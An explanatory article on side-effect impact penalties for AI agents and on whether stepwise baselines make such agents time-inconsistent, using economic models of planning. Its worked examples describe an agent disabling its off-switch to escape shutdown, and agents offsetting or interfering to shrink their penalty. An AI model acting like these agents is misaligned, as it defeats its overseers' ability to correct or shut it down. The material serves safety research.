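# Time inconsistency in agents penalised against a baseline that moves at every step

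## Impact penalties and the baselines they use

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an artificial agent's reward for making the world differ from some reference point, called the baseline. The penalty is meant to prevent side effects, which Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described on the podcast AXRP (2021) as effects on the environment that the agent's objective does not require. Her usual example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. If the designer rewards only a quick arrival and the shortest path runs through the vase, the robot breaks it, even though it could go around. The designer could add a rule about vases, then one about lamps, but could never list every side effect. A general penalty for changing things is an attempt to cover them all.

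One widely used version of the penalty resets the baseline after every action, measuring the agent's effect as the difference between the actual world and the world as it would have been if the agent had just done nothing instead. An agent with this penalty might be time-inconsistent, meaning that it might judge a plan differently halfway through despite having learned nothing unexpected since choosing it. Whether this happens depends on details of the penalty that are easy to confuse.

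Most of these penalties and baselines date from 2018 to 2020. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, had already discussed side effects and named the choice of baseline as one of the difficulties. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed comparing the world with one in which the agent had never been switched on, and Krakovna credits them in the AXRP interview with introducing the comparison with inaction. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, then split the penalty into a baseline and a measure of distance from it, so that researchers could study each separately. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the moving baseline in *Conservative Agency*. Later papers still use these terms. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*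 (2025) sets out the same three baselines and picks the moving one, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes side-effects research as penalising deviation from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action.

### The penalised reward

The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards). At each time step t, the world is in a state sₜ, which describes everything relevant, such as where the agent stands, whether the vase is whole and whether the door is open. The agent chooses an action aₜ and receives a reward r(sₜ, aₜ). The world then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁, with probabilities that depend only on sₜ and aₜ. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ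 is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now.

The "noop", short for "no operation", is the action of doing nothing, and Krakovna and colleagues give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Its meaning is obvious in a gridworld, a small board of squares that researchers use as a test environment, but less obvious for a real machine. If an agent driving a car on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the baseline is this crash, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

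With these pieces in place, the agent receives at each step

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where sₜ₊₁ is the state that the action led to, s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state at the same moment, d measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the price of a unit of difference. The formula puts a price on impact and forbids nothing. An agent with the task of making an omelette has to break eggs, and a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the charge. The second or two that a robot saves by walking through a vase does not.

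Designers often choose β by starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that lowering β in fixed steps can skip the usable values, whose range can be very small, and take the agent directly from doing nothing to acting unsafely.

The baseline represents what happens by default, good or bad, and is used to filter out changes that the agent did not cause. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), rejects the idea that the baseline is a target for how the world ought to be.

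### Three choices of baseline

In one of the test environments that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt.

Suppose, for illustration, that the episode lasts 20 steps, the vase breaks at step 3 if nobody touches it, and rescuing it earns a reward of 10, once. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step at which the vase is whole in the actual world and broken in the baseline, or the reverse, and there is no discounting. The agent can leave the vase alone, take it off at the first step and keep it off, or take it off at the first step and put it back at the second, in which case it breaks at step 5.

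The *starting-state baseline* is the agent's initial state, so s′ₜ = s₀ at every step. The vase was whole in s₀, so the agent incurs a penalty at every step where the vase is broken.

The *initial inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. In this baseline the vase is broken from step 3 onward, so the agent receives a penalty at every step where the real vase is intact.

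The *stepwise baseline* is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. It starts from sₜ₋₁, the state the agent actually reached, so it includes the effects of everything the agent did earlier. Once the vase is standing safely beside the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the baseline also contains an intact vase.

Reward minus penalties over the 20 steps comes out as follows.

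| Plan | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase alone | −18 | 0 | 0 |
| Take it off, keep it off | 10 | −8 | 10 |
| Take it off, put it back | −6 | 8 | 10 |

The starting-state baseline gives the right answer on this belt, but partly by luck. If the vase is replaced with a plate of sushi that a diner at the end of the belt is about to eat, and the reward is removed, the arithmetic hardly changes. The agent is penalised 18 if it lets the diner eat and nothing if it takes the plate away. Taking the plate is an example of *interference*, which means preventing changes the agent did not cause, in order to keep the world close to the baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines when an agent has an incentive to interfere. The task reward is set to zero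 everywhere, leaving only the impact term. If some policy then scores higher from the initial state than the default policy (doing nothing, say), the impact term creates an incentive to interfere.

Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the diner from eating the sushi, since the diner also eats it in the imagined world. But the vase still gets smashed, because the best plan in the middle column is to rescue it, collect the 10, and put it back on the belt. Undoing an effect to bring the world back to the baseline is called *offsetting*. It is unwanted here because rescuing the vase was the point of the task.

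The starting-state and initial inaction baselines, unlike the stepwise one, are *fixed baselines*. They are anchored at the start, and nothing the agent does afterwards changes them.

### Measuring the difference

Whole or broken is about the crudest measure d one could pick. A more general version of the same idea is a plain distance between descriptions. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write it down for a proposal by Armstrong, in which the designer lists a great many features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. Call the features φ₁, φ₂ and so on. One possible distance is the largest gap on any of them:

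d(s; s′) = maxᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)|

The penalty averages over chance outcomes where there are any, and it includes the agent's abilities only if the designer has listed them as features. Its weak point is the designer's choice of features. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an agent whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, this is a far larger impact than killing every human being.

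A different family of measures asks what the agent could still bring about. The simplest is reversibility: can the agent get back to the baseline state? Define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᵣᴺ]

where N is the number of steps that the policy takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and γᵣ is a discount factor for this purpose. If y is three steps away for certain and γᵣ = 0.9, its reachability is 0.729. If y is out of reach for good, its reachability is 0. A penalty of 1 − R(s; s′) then charges for losing the way back. But it reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, and an agent that has broken one vase pays no more for breaking a hundred.

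*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, repairs this by looking at every state there is:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

For each state x in the set of states S, the formula measures how much harder x is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, counting it as zero if x is easier to reach. It then averages these values over all states. With γᵣ = 1 in a deterministic world of 100 states, an action that makes 40 otherwise reachable states unreachable receives a penalty of 0.4. The measure can distinguish between more and less damaging actions even when the task leaves no reversible option. In a box-pushing puzzle, the agent cannot return to its starting position whichever way it pushes the box, but pushing the box into a corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it somewhere it can still move.

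*Attainable utility* goes further in the same direction. Instead of asking how easily the agent could reach each state, it asks how well the agent could achieve each of a set U of auxiliary goals, which are simply other reward functions:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/|U|) Σᵤ |Vᵤ(s′) − Vᵤ(s)|

Vᵤ(s) = max over policies of E[Σₖ γᵣᵏ u(sₖ)]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states the policy passes through, starting from s. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five produced cautious behaviour in their gridworlds.

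Because of the maximum in the second line, Vᵤ(s) is the best the agent could do at goal u if it dropped its task and worked on u from now on, even though it has no plan to do so. The penalty therefore depends on the agent's abilities as well as on the condition of vases and doors, and changing only those abilities can change the penalty. Relative reachability has the same maximum inside R.

The attainable utility penalty uses an absolute value, so it penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids being shut down becomes far better placed to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalise this.

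Turner and colleagues write their own version in terms of actions:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the value, for auxiliary goal i, of taking action a now and pursuing i as well as possible afterwards. They then divide by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, noop), so that the size of the penalty does not hang on the units of the auxiliary rewards. The stepwise baseline is already inside this formula, since each action faces a comparison with doing nothing in the same state.

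### The stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts

The rescued vase example prompted the move from the initial inaction baseline to the stepwise one. Turner and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for saving items thrown away by mistake. Under the initial inaction baseline, it has reason to throw them away again after collecting the reward, because it keeps being penalised for a single act for as long as the result lasts, 18 times in the belt example. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for an effect once, when it acts, and the effect then becomes part of the baseline. The agent has no continuing penalty to escape, so it has no reason to undo a success, and doing nothing always incurs zero penalty.

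They also had a broader reason, which is that each baseline rests on an assumption about what has arranged the world in a way worth preserving. For the starting state, it is the initial arrangement itself; for initial inaction, it is the processes that were already running; and for the stepwise baseline, it is processes that keep responding to what the agent does, including the people around it. Vika notes that the stepwise baseline also has a practical advantage, because computing it requires only the previous state, whereas the initial inaction baseline requires knowing how much time has passed since the beginning.

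In the last column of the table, however, keeping the vase and putting it back both score 10, so the agent is indifferent to whether the vase ends up broken. This is because the comparison extends only one step ahead, when a vase put back on the belt is still whole.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the drop, the vase is in the air in the actual state and still safe in the baseline, so it is not broken in either. By the time it hits the ground a few seconds later, doing nothing instead of the last action would not have saved it. The baseline therefore contains a broken vase too, and the agent is never penalised for the breakage.

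The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer compares two rollouts, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state. Right after the drop, the first ends with a broken vase and the second with a whole one, so the penalty applies to the act of dropping the vase. On the conveyor belt, if the agent loses 1 point whenever the two forecasts end differently, it scores 9 for rescuing the vase and keeping it, 8 for putting it back, and 0 for leaving it alone. Keeping the vase no longer ties with putting it back, so the agent keeps it.

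There are two ways to carry out the comparison. Turner and colleagues compare the forecasts at one chosen future step, which is simple but misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues replace the value V of a state with a weighted average along the whole forecast,

RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(s⁽ᵏ⁾)

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state after k steps of inaction, and then compare these averages.

With attainable utility, the one-step comparison fails for a further reason: each value is a maximum over the agent's later actions. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step at which the agent is still running. Disabling the switch at once has a value of 1/(1 − γ) for that goal, which is 250 at the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments. Doing nothing at the first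 step has a value of γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because the maximum is calculated as if the agent will disable the switch at the next opportunity. The penalty for escaping shutdown is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Rollouts fix this by simulating inaction until the shutdown has happened, and only then computing the values.

The forecast is also artificial, because it assumes that the agent takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that it can therefore include an agent's jump but not its landing. They suggest that the forecast should follow some other policy, perhaps the one the agent is using.

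Some offsetting is desirable, and Krakovna's own view shifted on this point. In a 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that must open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Closing the door would be offsetting, and it is what anyone would want the agent to do. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, because the forecast from an open door includes the wind. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase has become the default outcome, and the agent gains nothing by preventing it. This is *lock-in*, in which an effect becomes part of the baseline once it is caused, so undoing it no longer reduces the penalty. Because of such cases, they recommend going back to the initial inaction baseline and leaving it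 to the task reward to protect the results of the task.

Before the agent touches the door, doing nothing would leave the vase intact, but one step later, when the agent is on the doorstep, doing nothing would leave it broken. If the baseline moves like this at every step, does the agent still want the same thing from one step to the next?

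## What it means for an agent to be time-consistent

Economists asked whether people's wants stay the same over time long before anyone asked this about machines. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a man who has a fixed stock of goods, picks the best schedule for consuming it, and can reconsider as he goes along. Strotz concluded that the man will generally abandon the schedule, even if all his expectations come true.

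Research on impact penalties adopted the idea of time consistency, but not always with the same definition. In 2018 Alexander Turner, first author of *Conservative Agency*, proved that an agent with an attainable utility penalty is dynamically consistent (another term for time-consistent). Two years later Stuart Armstrong argued that such an agent is inconsistent, but he was testing for a different property.

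### Three tests

In Strotz's *plan test*, the agent chooses its best plan at time t, as if it could dictate all its later actions. It carries out the first part, then chooses again at a later time t′. It passes if the rest of the original plan is still at least as good as anything else it could do. An agent is time-consistent in the ordinary sense if it passes this test for every t and every later t′.

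The *value test* asks whether the agent gives a plan the same number whenever it evaluates it. If Uₜ(p) is the value that the agent at time t puts on the whole of plan p, including any part it has already carried out, the test requires

Uₜ′(p) = Uₜ(p)

for every plan p that is still possible at t′. Turner, posting as TurnTrout, proved this property for an agent that scores a plan by its usefulness for the task minus a penalty for each action. The agent carries forward the penalties for what it has already done. These and the penalties still to come always add up to the total it expected at the start, so the value of the plan stays put.

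The *restriction test* comes from Armstrong's *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020). Under this test, an agent is inconsistent between two times if, at the earlier time, it would give up some reward to limit what it can choose at the later time.

An agent that passes the value test also passes the plan test, because if no plan's value changes, no plan can overtake another. But the value test has to cover every plan, because the agent will switch if its chosen plan stays at 8 while another rises from 7 to 9.

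Turner's proof leaves out one case. Under his final formula, the agent ignores past penalties when it evaluates doing nothing from then on. Suppose an agent can act once or twice, each action has a penalty of 0.3, and the task is worth 0.6 after one action and 1 after two. At the start, acting twice scores 0.4 and acting once scores 0.3, so the agent plans to act twice. After the first action, acting again still scores 0.4, but stopping now scores 0.6 because the first penalty no longer counts. The agent stops, which fails both the value test and the plan test. Turner added the rule so that past penalties would have a lasting effect on the agent's choices. Removing the exception for inaction would restore consistency but defeat that purpose, because subtracting the same past penalties from every option doesn't change their order.

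### Why ordinary discounting passes the plan test

A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises its discounted sum of rewards. Let Vₜ be that sum counted from time t onward, and let A and B be two plans that start with the same action and lead to the same next state. Then

Vₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁

Vₜ(A) − Vₜ(B) = γ[Vₜ₊₁(A) − Vₜ₊₁(B)]

The first reward cancels because the two plans share it. Since γ is positive, whichever plan was better at time t is still better at t + 1.

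This is a case of Bellman's principle of optimality: the rest of a best plan is itself a best plan from whatever state the agent has reached. The principle also holds when chance is involved. If some state the agent might reach had a better continuation than the planned one, including it in the plan from the start would have raised the plan's expected value, so the original plan would not have been the best.

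The same agent fails the value test if it measures value from the present. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away is worth 8.1 now, 9 at the next step and 10 when it arrives. This change is harmless because the discounted values of all future rewards grow by the same factor at each step, so their ranking never changes.

Strotz derived the same result for continuous time and called it the "harmony case". He allowed the reward at each moment to depend on the past and the future in any way, as long as it does not depend on the date when the person evaluates the plan. He also distinguished two reasons for giving a date more or less weight. The first is the date itself. If a man looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, the date matters as much to him in January as in August. The second is how far away the date is, and this weight can change as the day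 approaches. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, confirms that if weights depend only on distance in time, exponential discounting (a fixed factor per step, like γ) is the only kind that guarantees consistency.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, identify two ways an objective can break Bellman's principle. The rewards may depend on the time or state from which the agent evaluates them, or the objective may contain a nonlinear function of an expected outcome, as it does for an investor who dislikes variance. The first is the one to look for in an impact penalty. A penalty that depends on a baseline can still have a fixed value for each transition between states. But if the penalty also depends on the state from which the agent plans, the two lines of algebra above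 no longer apply.

### Present bias and three kinds of planner

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), give a familiar example of a failure of time consistency. A worker has to do an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. On 1 February nearly everyone would choose 1 April, but when that day comes, most would put the job off.

They explain this with *present bias*, an extra weight on whatever is happening now. The person at time t maximises

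uₜ + β(γuₜ₊₁ + γ²uₜ₊₂ + …)

where uₜ is how pleasant or unpleasant time t is, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks everything except the present. With β = 1 this is ordinary discounting. Suppose that β is 0.8, that γ is 1, and that each hour of work counts as −1.

| Date of judgement | Work on 1 April | Work on 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | −5.6 | −6.4 |
| 1 April | −7 | −6.4 |

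The job is the same in both rows. On 1 February both dates lie in the future, so β reduces the weight of the seven hours and the eight hours equally. On 1 April the seven hours are immediate and count in full, while the eight hours are still multiplied by β, so the preference reverses for any β below 7/8.

The worker's behaviour depends on whether he foresees that he will change his mind. A *naive planner* makes his best plan, wrongly assumes that he will follow it, and plans again at each step. On 1 February he intends to work on 1 April, but he ends up working eight hours on 15 April. If he could put the job off every day, he might never start.

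A *sophisticated planner* has the same preferences but predicts how her later selves will choose, and picks her best response. Suppose the job would take six hours if done today, 1 February. The naive planner waits because he expects to do the job in April, which counts as only 5.6 hours to him now. The sophisticated planner knows that if she waits, she will do it on 15 April, which counts as 6.4 hours, so she does it today.

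A *committed planner* can bind herself to the plan she judges best at the start. She signs up irrevocably for 1 April and works seven hours that day, which is the best outcome by her standards in February, even though she would rather not work when the morning comes.

Strotz had described all three kinds of behaviour, calling the second "consistent planning" and the third "precommitment". Tyson traces the words "naive" and "sophisticated" to Robert Pollak, who in 1968 also found a mistake in Strotz's solution for the sophisticated planner. Economists have since modelled that planner as a series of selves playing a game against one another.

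A sophisticated planner carries out every plan she makes, because she rejects any she would not follow. An observer who checked only whether she kept to her plans would conclude that she is time-consistent, even if she is not. The plan test must therefore be applied to the plan she would choose if her later selves were sure to follow it.

### Paying to have fewer options

The naive planner fails the plan test but passes the restriction test. As O'Donoghue and Rabin point out, a person who expects to behave well tomorrow has no reason to restrict his choices today. The sophisticated planner, with identical preferences, fails both tests. If she cannot do the job in February, she expects to do it on 15 April, which on 1 February seems as burdensome to her as 6.4 hours of immediate work. Being sure of doing it on 1 April would reduce that to 5.6 hours, so she would spend up to 0.8 of an hour,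 or 48 minutes, on 1 February filling in forms that bind her to the earlier date.

Paying for fewer options does not necessarily reveal inconsistent preferences, though it can seem to. O'Donoghue and Rabin call devices such as Christmas savings clubs "smoking guns" that no time-consistent preferences could explain. Peysakhovich (2019) argues similarly, in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, that a rational agent can simply follow yesterday's plan and has no need to pay for help.

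There is a counterexample, though. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe a woman who in the morning chooses a restaurant and at lunchtime chooses between a vegetarian dish and a hamburger. She values a menu M at

U(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y)

where u(x) is how good a dish is for her when it is the only one available, and v(x) is how much it tempts her. The last term depends on the most tempting dish on the menu, whether or not she orders it.

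Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, and v is 0 for the vegetarian dish and 3 for the hamburger. With both on the menu, she orders the vegetarian dish, since 10 + 0 is greater than 4 + 3. But resisting the hamburger takes away 3, so the lunch is worth 7 to her. The same lunch is worth 10 at a restaurant that serves only the vegetarian dish. She would therefore give up as much as 3 units of value to have the hamburger removed from the menu, even though she would not order it.

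She never changes her mind. In the morning and at lunch, she values ordering the vegetarian dish at 7 and ordering the hamburger at 4 when both are on the menu. She passes the plan and value tests and fails only the restriction test.

If the hamburger's pull is 8 instead of 3, she gives in and eats it, and the menu is worth only 4 to her. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), Gul and Pesendorfer show that for finite choices without chance, their model can reproduce the behaviour of Strotz's consistent planner exactly. So an observer can't tell from the payment alone whether the person's preferences change over time.

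The disagreement is about what rewards may depend on. If they depend only on what the agent does and what happens to it, O'Donoghue and Rabin are right, and a consistent agent loses nothing by keeping an option it will not use. Gul and Pesendorfer also let rewards depend on what the agent could have chosen. An attainable utility penalty depends on this too, through the maximum in its formula. In Armstrong's example, a robot blocks its own way to a button it has no interest in pressing. He remarks that the robot is not trying to prevent anything its future self would want to do.

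An agent may also fail the restriction test because of other people. For example, a shopkeeper pays to limit her own choices when she buys a safe that nobody can open before morning, so that robbers will leave her alone. Armstrong excludes such cases by expecting consistency only outside game theory and anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact of one's own existence.

### What inconsistency costs

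The most obvious harm from time inconsistency is that the agent abandons its plan and wastes whatever it put into preparing for it. A naive planner who reconsiders continuously will follow each plan only for an instant before replacing it. Tyson quotes an earlier economics paper's conclusion that, in hindsight, the resulting behaviour "makes no sense from any point of view".

A trader can also profit from the inconsistency by offering the agent a series of deals, each of which it accepts, that together leave it worse off for certain. Such a scheme is usually called a money pump or a Dutch book. Selden and Wei, in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, list vulnerability to Dutch books among the problems that come with changing tastes, and Armstrong cares about inconsistency because it could allow a money pump.

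In the April job, suppose the employer has scheduled the naive worker for eight hours on 15 April. On 1 February the employer offers to move the job to 1 April in return for half an hour of extra work on the spot. The move is worth 0.8 to the worker, so he agrees. On 1 April the employer offers to move it back for another half hour. Delaying the job is now worth 0.6 to him, so he agrees again. He works eight hours on 15 April, as originally scheduled, and has done an extra hour for nothing. By his standards on either date, he would have been better off refusing both offers.

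The sophisticated planner refuses the first offer because she foresees accepting the second. She would pay for the move only if it were final. She takes a loss to bind herself, as people often do. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used.

This argument is much weaker against an agent that fails only the restriction test. If the woman at lunch pays 2 for a restaurant without hamburgers, she ends up with 8 instead of 7, and she never pays to have the hamburger back, so there is no cycle of trades. Someone who cared only about what she eats would still call it a waste, since she has the same dish either way. The designer of an AI has the same complaint if the agent gives up reward to shrink its penalty without doing the task any better or causing fewer side effects. The agent has gained by its own penalised reward, and its earlier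 and later selves may agree completely. The problem is that it is penalised for the wrong thing.

Some writers doubt that rationality requires consistency over time. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, defends the philosopher Brian Hedden's view that a person at different times is not a single decision-maker. Strotz shared some of this doubt. He saw nothing obviously irrational in a person whose wishes conflict over time, provided the person takes the conflict into account, and he thought it irrational to follow an old plan merely because it was once the best. Whatever rationality requires of people, someone designing an artificial agent can judge it by its whole run, and by that measure an hour of pointless work is a loss no matter which of the agent's selves agreed to it.

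### When a change of mind is not inconsistency

An agent that learns something may have good reason to change its plan. Strotz therefore asked only about people whose expectations come true. Similarly, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, considers agents who have stable basic desires and receive no relevant information between choices.

In a Markov decision process, a plan is a policy, so it already includes the agent's responses to events it can foresee. An agent whose policy is to have a picnic if it is dry and visit a museum if it rains is still following its plan when it visits the museum on a rainy day. But an event that the policy covers does not justify departing from it. A gambler who resolves to stop after losing 100 but keeps playing after that loss has abandoned his plan, even though the plan already allowed for the loss. Shefrin (2025) counts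 both abandoning such contingency plans and putting things off as dynamic inconsistency.

Information can also move a baseline. In one of Turner's examples, an agent can gain at most 1 from its task and believes there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a human will switch it off. The penalty for disabling the off-switch is 0.002, because doing nothing would almost certainly leave the agent running. Then the agent sees the human getting the switch ready. Doing nothing would now lead to shutdown, so the penalty for disabling the switch jumps to 1.9. This large change in the agent's valuation is due only to the new evidence.

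The agent that opens the front door on its way to the store could foresee both the wind and the shift in its baseline before it touched the door. If it planned to close the door behind it but no longer wants to once it is on the doorstep, nothing it has learned explains the change.

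## Penalties charged one step at a time

On the doorstep, the agent faces a different baseline from the one it faced indoors. This could overturn its plan only if the penalty for closing the door depended on where the agent stood when it made the plan. A per-step penalty doesn't depend on that. The agent is penalised for each action separately, relative to what would have followed if it had done nothing at that moment, and the penalties are added up. The agent may well leave the door open to the wind, but it will have planned to do so from the start.

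### A moving baseline inside an ordinary reward

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Let s⁰ be the state it would have reached by doing nothing in s. After the penalty, the agent's reward for this step is

r̃(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) − β · d(s′; s⁰)

The right-hand side depends only on the state the agent was in, the action it took there and the state it ended up in, not on the state in which it makes its plans.

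So r̃ is a reward like any other. Turner and colleagues note that their penalised reward "defines a new MDP", with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as the old one. The proof that ordinary discounting passes the plan test therefore still holds with r̃ in place of r. Two plans that begin with the same step share its penalty as well as its reward, so both cancel when the plans are compared.

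The proof's only assumption about the penalty is that a given transition incurs the same penalty no matter when the agent evaluates it. The baseline can still move at every step, because an agent that can predict its future state can also predict which baseline will apply there.

Inaction rollouts do not introduce time inconsistency. The forecast may wrongly predict what the agent will do next, but it depends only on s, a and s′, so the agent computes the same penalty when it plans the action and when it takes it. Attainable utility does not introduce inconsistency either, because it has a fixed value for each state, even though it depends on the actions available to the agent.

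The penalty for the same action does change early in training, because Turner and colleagues' agent learns how well it could achieve its auxiliary goals at the same time as it learns its task. They proved that the penalised reward converges with probability 1. If the agent revises its plans before the reward converges, it does so because it has learned something.

Time consistency doesn't require the stepwise baseline. A penalty that also depended on the time step, such as a larger penalty for breaking vases at step 12, would be just as consistent, provided the agent always evaluated step 12 in the same way.

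Economists have long used a similar moving baseline in *adjustment costs*, which a firm pays when it changes its workforce or its stock of machines. Each year's cost depends on the gap between this year's stock and last year's, so every purchase moves the baseline for the next one. Suppose the cost is the square of the number of machines added. A firm that wants ten machines would pay 100 to install them all at once, but only 25 + 25 = 50 to install five this year and five next year, so it chooses the second plan. A year later its baseline has moved from zero machines to five, and the remaining purchase costs 25, as the firm had expected, so it has no reason to change its plan.

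Adjustment costs can also make a firm keep something it would no longer buy. If removing a machine costs 3 and keeping it will lose 1 over the rest of its life, the firm keeps it. Economists call this lasting effect hysteresis. Keeping the machine is the best choice once it is there, and the firm may have allowed for that when it bought it, so an outsider who saw only the loss could wrongly conclude that the firm had made a mistake or changed its mind.

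### Signed and absolute differences

When an agent undoes one of its effects, this may cancel the earlier penalty, leave it in place, or add another, depending on how the penalty function treats the sign of a change.

Let V(s) be some quantity that the designer wants to preserve, such as how well the agent could achieve an auxiliary goal from state s. Suppose that nothing in the world changes unless the agent acts, so the stepwise baseline is simply the previous state. If the agent pays for every fall in V and receives the same amount for every rise, its payments over n steps add up to

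Σₜ [V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁)] = V(s₀) − V(sₙ)

When the penalties are summed, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. An agent that opens a door and then closes it receives no net penalty. With discounting, the cancellation is not quite complete, because the credit for closing the door comes later and counts for less. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 3 followed one step later by a credit of 3 leaves a net penalty of 0.3.

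*ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents for long visual tasks, combines both kinds of sum in one reward formula. At each step, the agent receives the change in its progress, minus a fixed penalty if it made an error. Over an episode, the progress terms add up to final progress minus initial progress, while the error penalties accumulate. An agent that loses progress and then regains it has no net loss from the progress terms, but no later action cancels the penalty for an error.

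Most impact penalties subtract nothing when V rises. Krakovna and colleagues treat how to count gains as a separate design choice from whether to use reachability or attainable utility. A *truncated* difference, max(V(s⁰) − V(s′), 0), penalises only losses, while an *absolute* difference, |V(s⁰) − V(s′)|, also penalises gains. If opening a door lowers V by 3 and closing it restores V, the total penalty is 0 with signed differences, 3 with truncated ones and 6 with absolute ones.

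Absolute differences do protect against gradual drift. By the triangle inequality, the penalties along any path add up to at least |V(s₀) − V(sₙ)|, the penalty for making the whole change at once, so an agent can't reduce its total by dividing a large change into small ones. With a squared penalty it could, just as the firm does. A change of ten units would be penalised 100 if made in one step but only 10 if made in ten equal steps. An absolute penalty therefore penalises the agent in full for moving the world away from where it began, but moving it back adds to the total.

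### Turner's ledger of past impacts

Turner first proposed the attainable utility penalty in 2018 and chose to penalise actions individually, both to stop the agent from offsetting its effects afterwards and to "ensure dynamic consistency". These two benefits come from different parts of the design.

In one of Turner's examples, the agent plans to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. It evaluates each action by comparing two forecasts that run to the end of the plan.

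| Action | Forecast with the action | Forecast without it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | open, wait, wait | wait, wait, wait |
| Walk | open, walk, wait | open, wait, wait |
| Sit | open, walk, sit | open, walk, wait |

Each forecast in the middle column appears again in the right-hand column one row down. If the agent added up signed differences, these pairs would cancel, leaving only a comparison between the whole plan and doing nothing for all three steps, which is the initial inaction baseline. Signed per-step penalties would therefore have the same effects as that baseline, including removing the penalty for rescuing a vase when the agent puts it back on the belt.

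Turner used absolute differences, so the total penalty never falls as terms are added. No further action can lower it, which prevents offsetting. Consistency requires only that each action has a fixed penalty, and signed differences would provide that too.

Turner's proof of consistency, Theorem 4, is about the score

u − Σₖ penaltyₖ / (N × unit)

Here, u is the plan's usefulness for the task, between 0 and 1. The unit is the penalty for a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and N sets how many units of impact the designer will tolerate. The penalties the agent carries forward form a ledger of past impacts.

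Suppose a plan has a usefulness of 0.9 and consists of three actions with scaled penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. At the start it scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. After two actions, the penalties already charged total 0.3 and a penalty of 0.1 is still to come, so the score is still 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. The theorem generalises this calculation. When outcomes depend on chance, an action may have more impact than the agent expected, and the score then changes because the agent has learned something.

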